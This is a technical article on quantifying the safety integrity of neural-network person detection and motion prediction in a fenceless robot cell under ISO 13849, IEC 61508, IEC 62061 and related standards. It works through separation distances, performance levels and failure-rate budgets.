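# Quantifying safety integrity for learned perception and motion prediction under functional-safety standards

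## Safety functions, dangerous failures and the learned chain

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. A fence protects people by standing between them and the machine, but a light curtain protects them only if its sensor registers the broken beam, its logic sends a stop signal and the motors stop. Standards for such control systems limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

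Engineers usually show that a system meets its limit by starting from data on parts such as relays and contactors, which wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure. Researchers now also build safety systems around trained neural networks that find people in camera images and predict where they will move. A network's errors depend on what is in front of the camera rather than on wear, so engineers can't look up its failure rate in a parts catalogue.

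### One control cycle

An example is a robot arm that picks parts from a tray and places them in a fixture. A worker refills the tray by hand and sometimes reaches in to straighten a part. The cell has no fence. Cameras monitor the space, and software must stop the arm before it can hit the worker.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, built and tested a system of this kind. With their settings, one pass from image to stop runs as follows:

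1. Two cameras each take 25 images a second, one every 40 milliseconds.
2. A person detector marks 13 body joints in each image and attaches an uncertainty to each.
3. Triangulation combines the two views into joint positions in three dimensions and carries the uncertainties along.
4. A motion predictor takes the last 50 poses, two seconds of movement, and forecasts the next ten, or 0.4 seconds.
5. The software draws a sphere around each forecast joint, large enough that it should contain the true position with 99.99% probability. Such a region is a prediction set. Joining neighbouring spheres gives capsules that cover the limbs.
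6. Every 4 milliseconds, a stop check takes the arm's next small step, adds a full braking manoeuvre to it, and compares the space the arm would sweep with the space the person might occupy until the arm is at rest. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm stays on the last path that passed the check, and that path ends in a standstill.

The check is a simple geometric calculation that runs 900,000 times an hour, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It relies on the output of two trained models, which together form the learned chain. The detector finds people in images, and the predictor estimates how they will move. If the chain puts the worker's arm in the wrong place, even a flawless check can still approve a motion that ends in contact.

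Processing time also matters, because the worker keeps moving while the system computes a prediction. Thumm and colleagues measured a median of 66 milliseconds per prediction on a fast desktop computer, which is longer than the interval between two images. They leave guaranteed timing to future work.

### The basic terms

A safety function is a control-system function whose failure can immediately increase risk. An example is stopping the arm when the worker comes too close. Placing parts accurately matters to the factory but is not a safety function. The safe state is the condition that the safety function brings about, which here means that the arm is at standstill and stays there while the worker is within reach.

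A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. For example, if the contactor that should cut motor power has welded shut, a stop command has no effect. This failure is dangerous even if nobody is near the arm at that moment. By contrast, if the detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the arm stops unnecessarily, and the factory loses a few seconds of production without putting anyone at risk.

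Thumm and colleagues define a dangerous failure more narrowly, to suit their calculation, as the arm touching the person although the check had passed the motion. They call a joint outside its prediction set only a prediction failure, because the arm is elsewhere during most such errors. Whether a model's error should count as a failure at all is disputed.

The standards limit the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (written PFHd or PFH_D in older texts). Collaborative robot cells commonly need a PFH below one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, a single machine running day and night would average one dangerous failure in about 114 years. A thousand cells running 4,000 hours a year each would average four a year in total.

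Failures come from two kinds of cause. A random hardware failure, such as the welded contactor, results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time, so a rate describes it well. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how engineers rate parts like the contactor under ISO 13849. They derive a mean time to dangerous failure from the number of switching cycles by which a tenth of tested parts have failed, the fraction of those failures that are dangerous, and the intended service life. Electronic parts already come with a failure rate. The engineers then account for redundancy, the share of dangerous faults that the system's own diagnostics catch, and causes that could disable both channels at once.

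A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Suppose the detector's training images showed only standing workers, and it misses a worker who kneels to pick up a screw. It will miss the next kneeling worker too. Replacing the computer with an identical one would not help, and a second identical channel would probably fail at the same moment. The standards therefore also set requirements for how people specify, design and test a system. Thumm and colleagues note of their own result that a low enough PFH is necessary but not sufficient for a given rating, because ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture and measures against systematic and software faults.

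Residual risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm that remains after all protective measures have been taken. In this cell, it includes the risk that a worker trips and falls towards the arm. The third edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, expressly excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2024), so a cell can comply fully with the standard and still carry that risk.

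### Which standard governs what

Four standards set the frame:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.
- IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508 to machinery and keeps the SIL scale.
- ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems and grades them by performance level (PL), from a to e.
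- ISO 10218 is specific to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, Part 2 its integration into a working cell.

IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 overlap, and a machine builder may choose either. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, ISO 13849 is the older approach and is more familiar to many builders.

ISO 10218-2 is the most important standard for the example cell, and it takes precedence where its provisions differ from those of a general machinery standard. The 2025 edition (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace, and places the rule on separation distance in a binding annex. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. A designer therefore has to validate the arm, cameras, software, layout and task together.

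ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, although a new edition had appeared three months earlier. For dated references, only the cited edition applies. Designers will therefore encounter both "intrusion distance", the term in the older texts, and "reaching distance", the new edition's term for the same thing.

### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared space. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* reproduces this definition. The distance may be fixed or vary over time. Slowing or stopping the robot to maintain it is called speed and separation monitoring. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016)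 is a guide to the method.

The formula, as set out in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, is a plain sum:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

This example assumes the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared come from tests with an industrial arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). At that deceleration, the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop. The intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the worker's position come from an example in *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol from COVR, a European project on robot safety. For the arm's own position, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò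 and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical accuracy of industrial robots at better than a millimetre.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
| Sr | Robot travel before braking begins | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ss | Robot travel while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can enter the sensing field before detection | property of the sensor | 0.20 |
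| Zd | Uncertainty of the person's measured position | property of the sensor | 0.05 |
| Zr | Uncertainty of the robot's position | property of the robot | under 0.001 |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.48 |

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a separate term for a hazard that moves during the stop. With these inputs, it gives the same 0.35 metres of robot travel, plus an allowance if the arm could still be speeding up during the reaction time.

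A small delay in stopping can turn a pass into a fail. In COVR's example, 1.85 metres was available. A stop that took 0.49 seconds required the sensor to trigger at 1.844 metres and passed, but a repeat that took 0.53 seconds required 1.898 metres and failed.

The intrusion distance of 0.20 metres is an optimistic assumption about the sensor. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, calculates the distance required for a sensor mounted above a robot, with a response time of 0.3 seconds. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, it detects the upper arm from the elbow, so the designer allows only for the forearm and hand, and the required distance is 973 millimetres. At 70 millimetres the sensor may miss the arm, so the designer allows for a full arm's reach, and the distance rises to 1,450 millimetres. Going from 70 to 200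 millimetres adds only another 130. A model that locates wrists directly could also reduce this allowance, provided that it detects them reliably.

### The fixed approach speed and its cost

The largest entry in the table is the worker's own movement, about three fifths of the total. The assumption is that the worker walks straight at the arm at 1.6 metres per second from the instant of detection.

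Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives approach speeds of 2.0 metres per second for the upper limbs and 1.6 for walking. A designer who calculates with 2.0 and gets more than half a metre may use 1.6 instead, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. The example cell needs 1.70 metres at the higher speed, so the designer may use the lower one and the distance remains 1.48 metres. DGUV also applies 1.6 to three-dimensional detection zones, and COVR prescribes it wherever the system cannot safely measure the person's speed. Thumm and colleagues use the stricter 2.0 for every body part in every direction, which makes sense for a system that tracks hands separately from the trunk.

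ISO describes these speeds as proven in practical experience. They are also simple to apply, since nobody has to know what the worker intends. But the assumption restricts the robot's speed whatever the worker is doing. Solving the formula for the arm's speed, with the same inputs, gives the maximum speed allowed at a given distance. With the worker 0.8 metres away, the arm may approach at 0.36 metres per second. At 0.49 metres it must stand still. Both limits apply even if the worker has not moved for a minute and is facing away.

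Parma and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation that replayed recorded human movement. Over 15,000 seconds, a conventional controller with the fixed-speed rule averaged 15% of nominal speed, which is hard to justify in production. It completed 41 laps of its task, while a controller that used the person's measured acceleration completed 994. The second controller could also leave its planned path to get around the person, and strayed badly from it, so better information about the person explains only part of the gap.

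Many real cells use cruder rules than the formula. Faroni and colleagues report that integrators often rely on static zones or a simple person-present signal, and in their simulated cell the robot halts whenever the worker is within 1.2 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the common practice of always running the robot at the speed allowed for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace.

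Prediction is appealing because, if the designer could rely on the worker staying put for the next 0.55 seconds, the 0.88 metres would no longer be needed and the arm could keep its full speed at 0.60 metres. The designer needs a forecast with a margin that reflects its uncertainty. Measuring the worker's present speed is not enough, because someone who is standing still now can lunge a moment later.

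The learned prediction sets of Thumm and colleagues had a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times less than the 0.686 cubic metres of sets grown at the fixed 2.0 metres per second. But the true joint positions fell outside the learned sets in 160 cases per million, compared with 5 per million for the fixed-speed sets. The test favoured the fixed-speed sets, because the researchers had first removed all movements faster than 2.0 metres per second.

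The learned forecast gives the robot back much of its working space, but it is wrong more often than the fixed speed. A designer who uses the fixed speed can cite decades of industrial practice. What must the designer show about the models and the cell around them before a learned forecast may replace the fixed speed?

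## Setting the target failure rate

Before the designer can judge the models, someone has to decide how reliably the cell must stop the arm. This target depends on the harm the arm could do, so it is the same whether a light curtain or a neural network detects the worker.

The designer first reduces the hazard itself. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, ranks inherently safe design above safeguards, and safeguards above warnings and training. A slower arm or a padded gripper can make the target failure rate less strict before the cell has any safety function. For the remaining risk, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 provide different methods for setting the target.

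### From the risk graph to a performance level

ISO 10218-2 takes precedence for a robot cell, so the designer checks it first. Its 2011 edition required PL d with a two-channel structure unless the risk assessment justified something else.

Where ISO 10218-2 does not settle the level, the designer can use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a decision tree with three branchings. Lundteigen gives the choices:

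- **Severity:** S1 is slight, normally reversible injury. S2 is serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
- **Exposure:** F1 means that people face the hazard seldom or briefly, F2 that they face it often or for long.
- **Avoidance:** P1 means that a person can avoid the harm under specific conditions, P2 that this is scarcely possible.

| Severity and exposure | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | PL a | PL b |
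| S1, F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2, F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2, F2 | PL d | PL e |

In the example cell, the arm can crush a finger against the fixture, so the severity is S2. The worker reaches in many times a shift, so the exposure is F2. The worker faces the arm, sees it coming and has room to pull back, which supports P1. With these ratings, the required level is PL d.

If the tray could trap the worker's hand, P2 would apply instead of P1 and the level would rise to PL e, with a failure-rate ceiling ten times lower. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, acknowledges that every method of risk estimation produces some variance because the criteria are subjective. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* lists a change to the P parameter among the 2023 revisions, so a designer who reuses an older assessment should check it again. If padding and a lower speed made every likely injury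 reversible, P1 and the same exposure would lead to PL b.

### From tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 starts from an explicit statement of how much risk is tolerable. That figure has to come from law, industry practice or the company's own criteria, not from the standard. The designer then estimates how often the harm would occur without the safety function and divides this frequency by the tolerable one to get the required risk reduction. Other measures may provide part of the reduction, and the safety function has to provide the rest.

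Suppose the company will tolerate one serious injury in 10,000 years of operation at 4,000 hours a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose also that the worker crosses the arm's path ten times an hour, and that one crossing in ten would cause a serious injury if the arm never stopped for people. Without the safety function, the cell would cause an average of one serious injury per hour, so the function must reduce the rate by a factor of 40 million.

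Under the same assumptions, if one in ten failures to stop causes a serious injury and the company notices and repairs the fault after the first failure, the function may fail dangerously 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which corresponds to SIL 2. The calculation does not raise this rate to account for the hours when the worker is elsewhere, because a welded contactor stays welded until the worker comes back. If half of the failures caused a serious injury, the allowed rate would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which corresponds to SIL 3.

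Machine builders rarely have figures like these, so IEC 62061 uses scores instead. In Lundteigen's description, the designer adds scores for exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm, then finds the SIL in a matrix of this sum against severity. The example cell might score 5 for exposure more than once an hour, 3 for a possible event and 3 for harm that people can rarely avoid, a total of 11. For that total, the matrix gives SIL 2 if the worst outcome is a broken limb or a lost finger, and SIL 3 if it is the loss of an eye. The ISO 13849 graph puts all of these injuries under S2, so the two machinery standards can set different levels for the same cell.

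For the example, PL d and SIL 2 are reasonable choices as long as the gripper carries nothing sharp at face height.

### The bands of allowed failure rates

Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. A band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

| PFH, per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
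| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 |

A PL d function must fail less than once in a million hours, but it may fail less often than the lower limit of the PL d range. If the company has calculated its own target, such as the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in the example, a function at 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would reach SIL 2 but miss that target.

SIL 4 exists in IEC 61508 but not in the machinery standards. Lundteigen suggests that this is because machines depend too much on their operators. SIL 4 would require human error to introduce less than one dangerous fault in roughly 100 million hours.

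### Why the hourly measure applies

IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year, such as closing a valve to shut off a chemical reactor in an emergency. The scale limits the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| SIL | Average probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

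For the valve, the risk depends on whether it is broken when the emergency comes. Periodic tests limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. If the valve fails dangerously once in a million hours and technicians test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The probability of finding the valve broken at a random moment is then about 0.0044, which is within the SIL 2 range.

The worker reaches into the robot cell several times an hour, so a lasting fault usually causes a failed stop before a test can detect it. Almost every dangerous failure becomes a hazardous event, so the right measure of the risk is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. This classification depends on how often someone needs the arm to stop, not on how often the cameras take images.

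The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 excludes rarely used functions, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current consolidated edition of IEC 62061, covers functions in frequent or continuous use. Lundteigen classes a function as continuous if it is part of the machine's normal control, such as keeping its speed within limits. Speed and separation monitoring fits that description.

Confusing the two scales can make a detector look far better than it is. Suppose a detector fails to stop the arm on one approach in a thousand. That would meet SIL 2 on the per-demand scale. But at ten approaches an hour, the detector would fail to stop the arm once every 100 hours on average, which is ten thousand times the maximum failure rate for PL d.

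### What a performance level requires besides a rate

ISO 13849 derives a subsystem's level from its structure and how well it handles faults. The designer needs four pieces of information.

The category describes the structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without tests, and category 1 uses components with a proven record. Category 2 adds tests at suitable intervals. Categories 3 and 4 usually have two channels, so that the function still works after any single fault. In category 4, it must also work when undetected faults accumulate.

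The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) describes how reliable each channel is. It is the reciprocal of the channel's dangerous failure rate.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. Coverage counts as low from 60%, medium from 90%, and high from 99%. For a channel with several parts, the designer averages their coverages, giving more weight to parts that fail more often.

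Categories 2, 3 and 4 require resistance to common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as a voltage surge or an overheated cabinet, disables both channels at once. The designer scores protective measures, such as separate cabling, on a checklist and needs at least 65 points.

The table shows how the first three combine, using Lundteigen's summary of the standard:

| Category | Diagnostic coverage | MTTF_D 3–10 years | 10–30 years | 30–100 years |
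|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | PL a | PL b | – |
| 1 | none | – | – | PL c |
| 2 | low | PL a | PL b | PL c |
| 2 | medium | PL b | PL c | PL d |
| 3 | low | PL b | PL c | PL d |
| 3 | medium | PL c | PL d | PL d |
| 4 | high | – | – | PL e |

Small differences in coverage can change the performance level. Lundteigen gives the example of a saw whose door switch detects 60% of its dangerous failures and whose contactor detects 75%, for a weighted average of 73.6%. Lundteigen treats this as medium coverage and accepts category 2 for a function that needs PL d, but by the bands above, the coverage is low and supports only PL c.

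The standard also stops designers from using excellent parts to make up for a weak structure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, explains that designers may credit a channel with an MTTF_D of at most 100 years in categories B to 3, and 2,500 years in category 4. A hundred years corresponds to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, just above the PL d ceiling, so a single untested channel cannot reach PL d. For the example cell, this rules out one camera and one computer without diagnostics, even if the detector on that computer never missed anyone.

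IEC 62061 allows more freedom in the structure but sets a minimum number of hardware faults that a subsystem must tolerate. In Lundteigen's example, 85% of a contactor's failures are harmless or detectable. A SIL 1 function may use one such contactor, but a SIL 2 function needs two.

### How much a second channel helps

A calculation with IEC 62061's simplified formula shows why common causes matter so much. For two identical channels, either of which can stop the machine, Lundteigen gives

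PFH = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel, T is the interval between full inspections, and β is the share of failures that affect both channels. The first term covers two independent failures within the same interval, and the second covers failures of both channels from a common cause.

Two redundant channels, each with 100 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours and inspected every 20 years, would fail together 1.8 times per billion hours if they shared no causes of failure. If β, the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other, is 2%, the rate is 3.7, of which 2 come from common causes. If β is 10%, the rate is 11.4, of which 10 come from common causes. Better parts lower both the independent and common-cause rates, but a third identical channel would not lower the common-cause rate.

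Neural networks make this harder to assess, because two networks trained on similar images may miss the same kneeling worker.

### Adding up the whole function

A safety function fails if any subsystem in the line from sensor to motor fails. As long as the rates are small, the designer can simply add them. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites a published Siemens example of an emergency stop with a safety controller and two contactors. The paper gives these results, shown here as dangerous failures per billion hours:

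| Subsystem | Parts | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency-stop device | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation | controller 2.00, input module 1.00, output module 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | 7.36 | 12.42 |

The PL d ceiling is 1,000 failures per billion hours. The emergency stop uses 0.74% of it by the ISO 13849 method and 1.24% by the IEC 62061 method, so "under one per cent" is true only by the ISO 13849 method.

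Much of the difference comes from the assumptions about common-cause failures. The IEC 62061 calculation uses a β of 10%, while ISO 13849's simplified method uses 2%. ISO notes that the two methods usually give somewhat different values, and that the IEC 62061 equations are sometimes very conservative for two-channel systems with tests. The limit on MTTF_D probably explains why the difference is reversed for detection. A channel at the 2,500-year limit has 45.7 dangerous failures per billion hours, and 2% of that is 0.91, almost exactly the published ISO 13849 value.

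In the robot cell, the cameras and the learned chain replace the emergency-stop device. The controller, its modules and the contactors remain, and together they contribute 6.45 dangerous failures per billion hours by the ISO 13849 method or 12.30 by the other method. This leaves about 99% of the PL d ceiling and more than 95% of the company's stricter target of 250 per billion hours. The remainder has to cover hardware failures in the cameras and the vision computer as well as errors of the models.

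This generous remainder depends on using parts of the same class and on how often they operate. Lundteigen's saw uses a type of contactor of which 10% fail dangerously within two million cycles. That gives about 2 dangerous failures per billion hours if the contactor switches once a day, and about 2,000 if it switches once a minute for 16 hours a day. At the higher rate, 75% diagnostic coverage leaves about 500 undetected, which is half of the PL d ceiling, and the contactor would need replacement after 5.7 years. A detector that often mistakes coats for people could therefore wear out the contactors if each false alarm cut the motor power. A designer can avoid this by using the drive's own safe-stop function for routine stops, if the drive is suitably rated.

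### Common errors

A worker's protection depends on the safety level of the whole function, even if a supplier advertises a camera or controller as "SIL 3". Suppose the sensor, controller and drive each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Each is in the PL d band, but together they reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c. IEC now uses the term "maximum SIL" for a subsystem, which makes it clearer that the figure is an upper limit for functions that use the part. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid cell whose light curtain and safety controller are capable of PL e, but it claims no level for the complete robot because nobody has established a failure rate for the software that brings the robot to a balanced standstill.

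Describing a system only by its category is another mistake. "Category 3" describes a structure, and the table above shows that a system with that structure can have any PL from b to d. TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 calls for a PFH and a PL or SIL instead.

The most serious error for a learned chain is to treat the PFH band as the whole requirement. The Siemens emergency stop has a failure rate, calculated by the ISO 13849 method, that is low enough for the SIL 4 band, but it is rated PL e and SIL 3 because the rating also depends on structure and development. IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable subsystems, so the developer of a camera system with trained models must use IEC 61508 for those requirements.

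ISO states that PFH covers only random hardware failures and that the other requirements of ISO 13849-1 address systematic failures. The 99% that the conventional parts leave unused is therefore an allowance for random hardware failures. A designer who wants to count the models' errors against that allowance must first justify assigning them a failure rate.

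## Deciding whether a model's errors count as dangerous failures

When the worker from the earlier example kneels to pick up a screw, the detector finds nobody in either camera image for three seconds. The stop check compares the arm's path with an empty space, so the arm keeps moving. Nothing in the cell is broken. The cameras deliver sharp images, the computer runs the network as the developers trained it, and the contactors would open on command.

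When a model misses a worker, the designer and the assessor have to agree on what kind of event that is before they can compare it with a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. Some safety engineers would count it toward the allowed rate of random failures. Others call it a systematic failure, which only better development can prevent, and still others call it a performance limit that involves no failure.

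### Why the usual division is hard to apply

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions (published in an identical Indian edition by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024), describes how engineers came to distinguish random from systematic failures. When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers concentrated on random hardware failures. As software came to perform more of these functions, they turned to the systematic failures that people introduce during design.

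Software receives no failure rate under this scheme. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, explains that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but that a developer who meets all the requirements of the standard may consider the target failure rate achieved. The developer of a light curtain's software therefore follows the prescribed methods of specification, coding and testing, and the software adds nothing to the calculated PFH.

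A trained network is software, and it makes the same error every time it receives the same image. On the shop floor, however, no two images are identical, so the errors come at irregular times and look like random failures. If a detector misses every kneeling worker, and the worker kneels once in an eight-hour shift to pick up dropped screws, the cell has one miss every eight hours. The misses are irregular only because the screws fall at irregular times.

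The rate therefore depends on both the network and the workplace. At a station where nobody kneels, the same detector would have no such misses. This dependence alone doesn't rule out a failure rate, since a contactor's rate also depends on how often it switches. But contactors wear out one at a time, while every cell with this detector has the same gap in detection from its first day. The misses also cluster, whereas the usual PFH formulas assume a constant rate. For example, a worker who spills a box of screws may kneel twenty times in ten minutes.

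### Charging the errors to the failure-rate budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for giving model errors part of the random-failure budget. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland. They note that a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required SIL is the same whatever is inside. They argue that machine learning amounts to fitting a statistical model to data, and that decisions based on such a model have an error probability. The model's behaviour must be statistically predictable, even though nobody can predict each decision.

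Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of the "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread σ, and the system calls everything above a threshold z "right". If it is dangerous to mistake a "left" object for a "right" one, the probability of the dangerous error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The developers know m and σ only from a sample, so they insert the least favourable values within the confidence limits. They then add 2γ, where γ is the probability that a true value lies outside its limit.

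For a SIL 1 function on the per-demand scale, the total probability of dangerous failure may not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe suggest allocating 0.05 to hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. These figures require the threshold to be at least 1.96 spreads above the least favourable mean. The robot cell would need the hourly scale, but a share of the total could be reserved for the algorithm in the same way.

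There is a strong practical argument for this position. The conventional parts of the cell contribute at most about 12 dangerous failures per billion hours. If model errors didn't count as dangerous failures, the designer could report that figure for a cell that misses a worker every shift. Under the budget approach, the designer counts each failure to detect the kneeling worker, and the count divided by the hours of operation has to fit within the share reserved for the learned chain. Thumm and colleagues also take this approach when they calculate a PFH for their learned chain.

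Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution of the data is known, and nobody can write down the distribution of all images of workers. They illustrate the danger of this assumption with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The sets agree in all the relevant statistics to at least two decimal places, yet a straight line suits only one of them. Similarly, two detectors could each miss one person in 10,000, but one might spread its misses over all postures while the other misses only people who kneel.

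They therefore want the assessor to examine the model, the choice of training data, the treatment of outliers and the measure of fit before accepting any error probability. They leave the complete safety argument as a research challenge, even for sorting points in a plane into two classes. Their alternative is a simple conventional system, with the required SIL, that checks every dangerous decision and can block it. The stop check in the example cell is simple enough, but it takes the worker's position from the learned chain, so it can't detect the chain's errors.

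### Treating the errors as systematic failures

Missing the kneeling worker closely fits the definition of a systematic failure. Under IEC 61508, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate such a failure. The detector missed the worker because nobody listed postures in the data specification. The remedy is to list them, collect the missing images, retrain the detector and test it again. The developers should also look for similar omissions, such as workers who are sitting or carrying a box that hides their upper body.

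People who take this view can object that a failure rate makes a known defect look acceptable. If workers knelt rarely enough, a manufacturer could ship a detector that never finds a kneeling person and still stay within the allowed failure rate. An assessor who found an equally repeatable bug in ordinary code would ask for a fix, however rarely the bug occurred.

With a network, though, the developer can't show that the correction has worked. An engineer can trace a wrong decision in conventional software to the responsible line of code, but according to TR 5469, the learned parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. Retraining on images of kneeling workers will probably reduce the misses, but it may leave some and create new ones elsewhere.

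The specification is another difficulty, because a tester can't derive a complete set of test cases from a goal such as "detect every person in the cell." The same technical report lists vague specifications and complex surroundings as obstacles to showing that an AI system is safe.

Permission to consider the target achieved also depends on experience, because IEC bases its requirements against systematic faults on judgement and practical experience from industry. Industry has far less experience with neural networks than with conventional code. A developer could follow every step of a good process and still have a detector that misses one kneeling worker in a thousand, and the assessor could not tell from the process alone whether that is good enough.

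### Treating the errors as a limit of performance

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise without any fault, either because the function as designed is not good enough for some situations or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The first cause is called a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that turn it into a hazard are called triggering conditions. In the cell, the triggering condition might be a worker in grey overalls kneeling in front of a grey fixture. The detector works as designed, but the contrast is too low for it to detect the worker.

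In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show why a search for faults can overlook such hazards. They analysed a driving feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering.

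The team first assessed this hazard under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars. They rated it QM because the driver remains responsible, meaning ordinary quality management is enough and no integrity level applies. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard had severity S2 (severe injury, survival probable) and controllability C2 (normally controllable), and the standard required an assessment of the residual risk.

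The difference comes partly from exposure. ISO 26262 lowers the rating of rare situations, and its table gives QM for S2 and C2 only in the two lowest exposure classes. The ISO 21448 screening, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, uses only severity and controllability. Their example shows how the method flags a hazard, but it doesn't estimate the risk, which they assume exceeds the acceptance criterion. They then add a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road.

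A designer applying this method to the robot cell would set an acceptance criterion for the whole cell, then derive a test target for each type of situation, such as workers kneeling, workers reaching across the tray, or two workers partly hiding each other. The criterion could follow an established principle, for example that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Separate targets direct testing to the difficult cases, unlike a single average rate.

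ISO 21448 does not apply to machinery, however, and the machinery standards have no table for converting a fulfilled acceptance criterion into a performance level. The designer could express the criterion as a maximum number of missed workers per hour, but that would again be a failure rate and would raise the same questions about whether the test data represent the workplace.

### Combining the three

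The three positions differ more in what the designer can claim than in what the designer has to do. Under any of them, the designer has a reason to correct a detector that never finds kneeling workers. Braband and Schäbe require representative training data, the systematic view requires developers to remove the cause, and under ISO 21448 kneeling would be a triggering condition.

They differ on the misses that remain afterwards, whose causes nobody can identify. Only measuring how often these misses occur can show whether they are tolerable. The most defensible course is to apply the development requirements in full, search for triggering conditions, and then measure the rate of the remaining errors. Complete documentation, including the data specification, and a low error rate are both necessary.

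The designer should report this rate next to the hardware PFH but as a separate figure, because ISO limits PFH to random hardware failures. Their sum must still stay below the target from the risk assessment, since the worker is exposed to both kinds of failure. An assessor who rejects the budget approach can then still use the measured rate as test evidence.

### The entry on AI in the 2010 edition

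A software architecture table in Part 3 of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The claim that the standard forbids AI, which designers sometimes hear, comes from this entry. The entry would seem to apply to a detector for a PL d or SIL 2 function.

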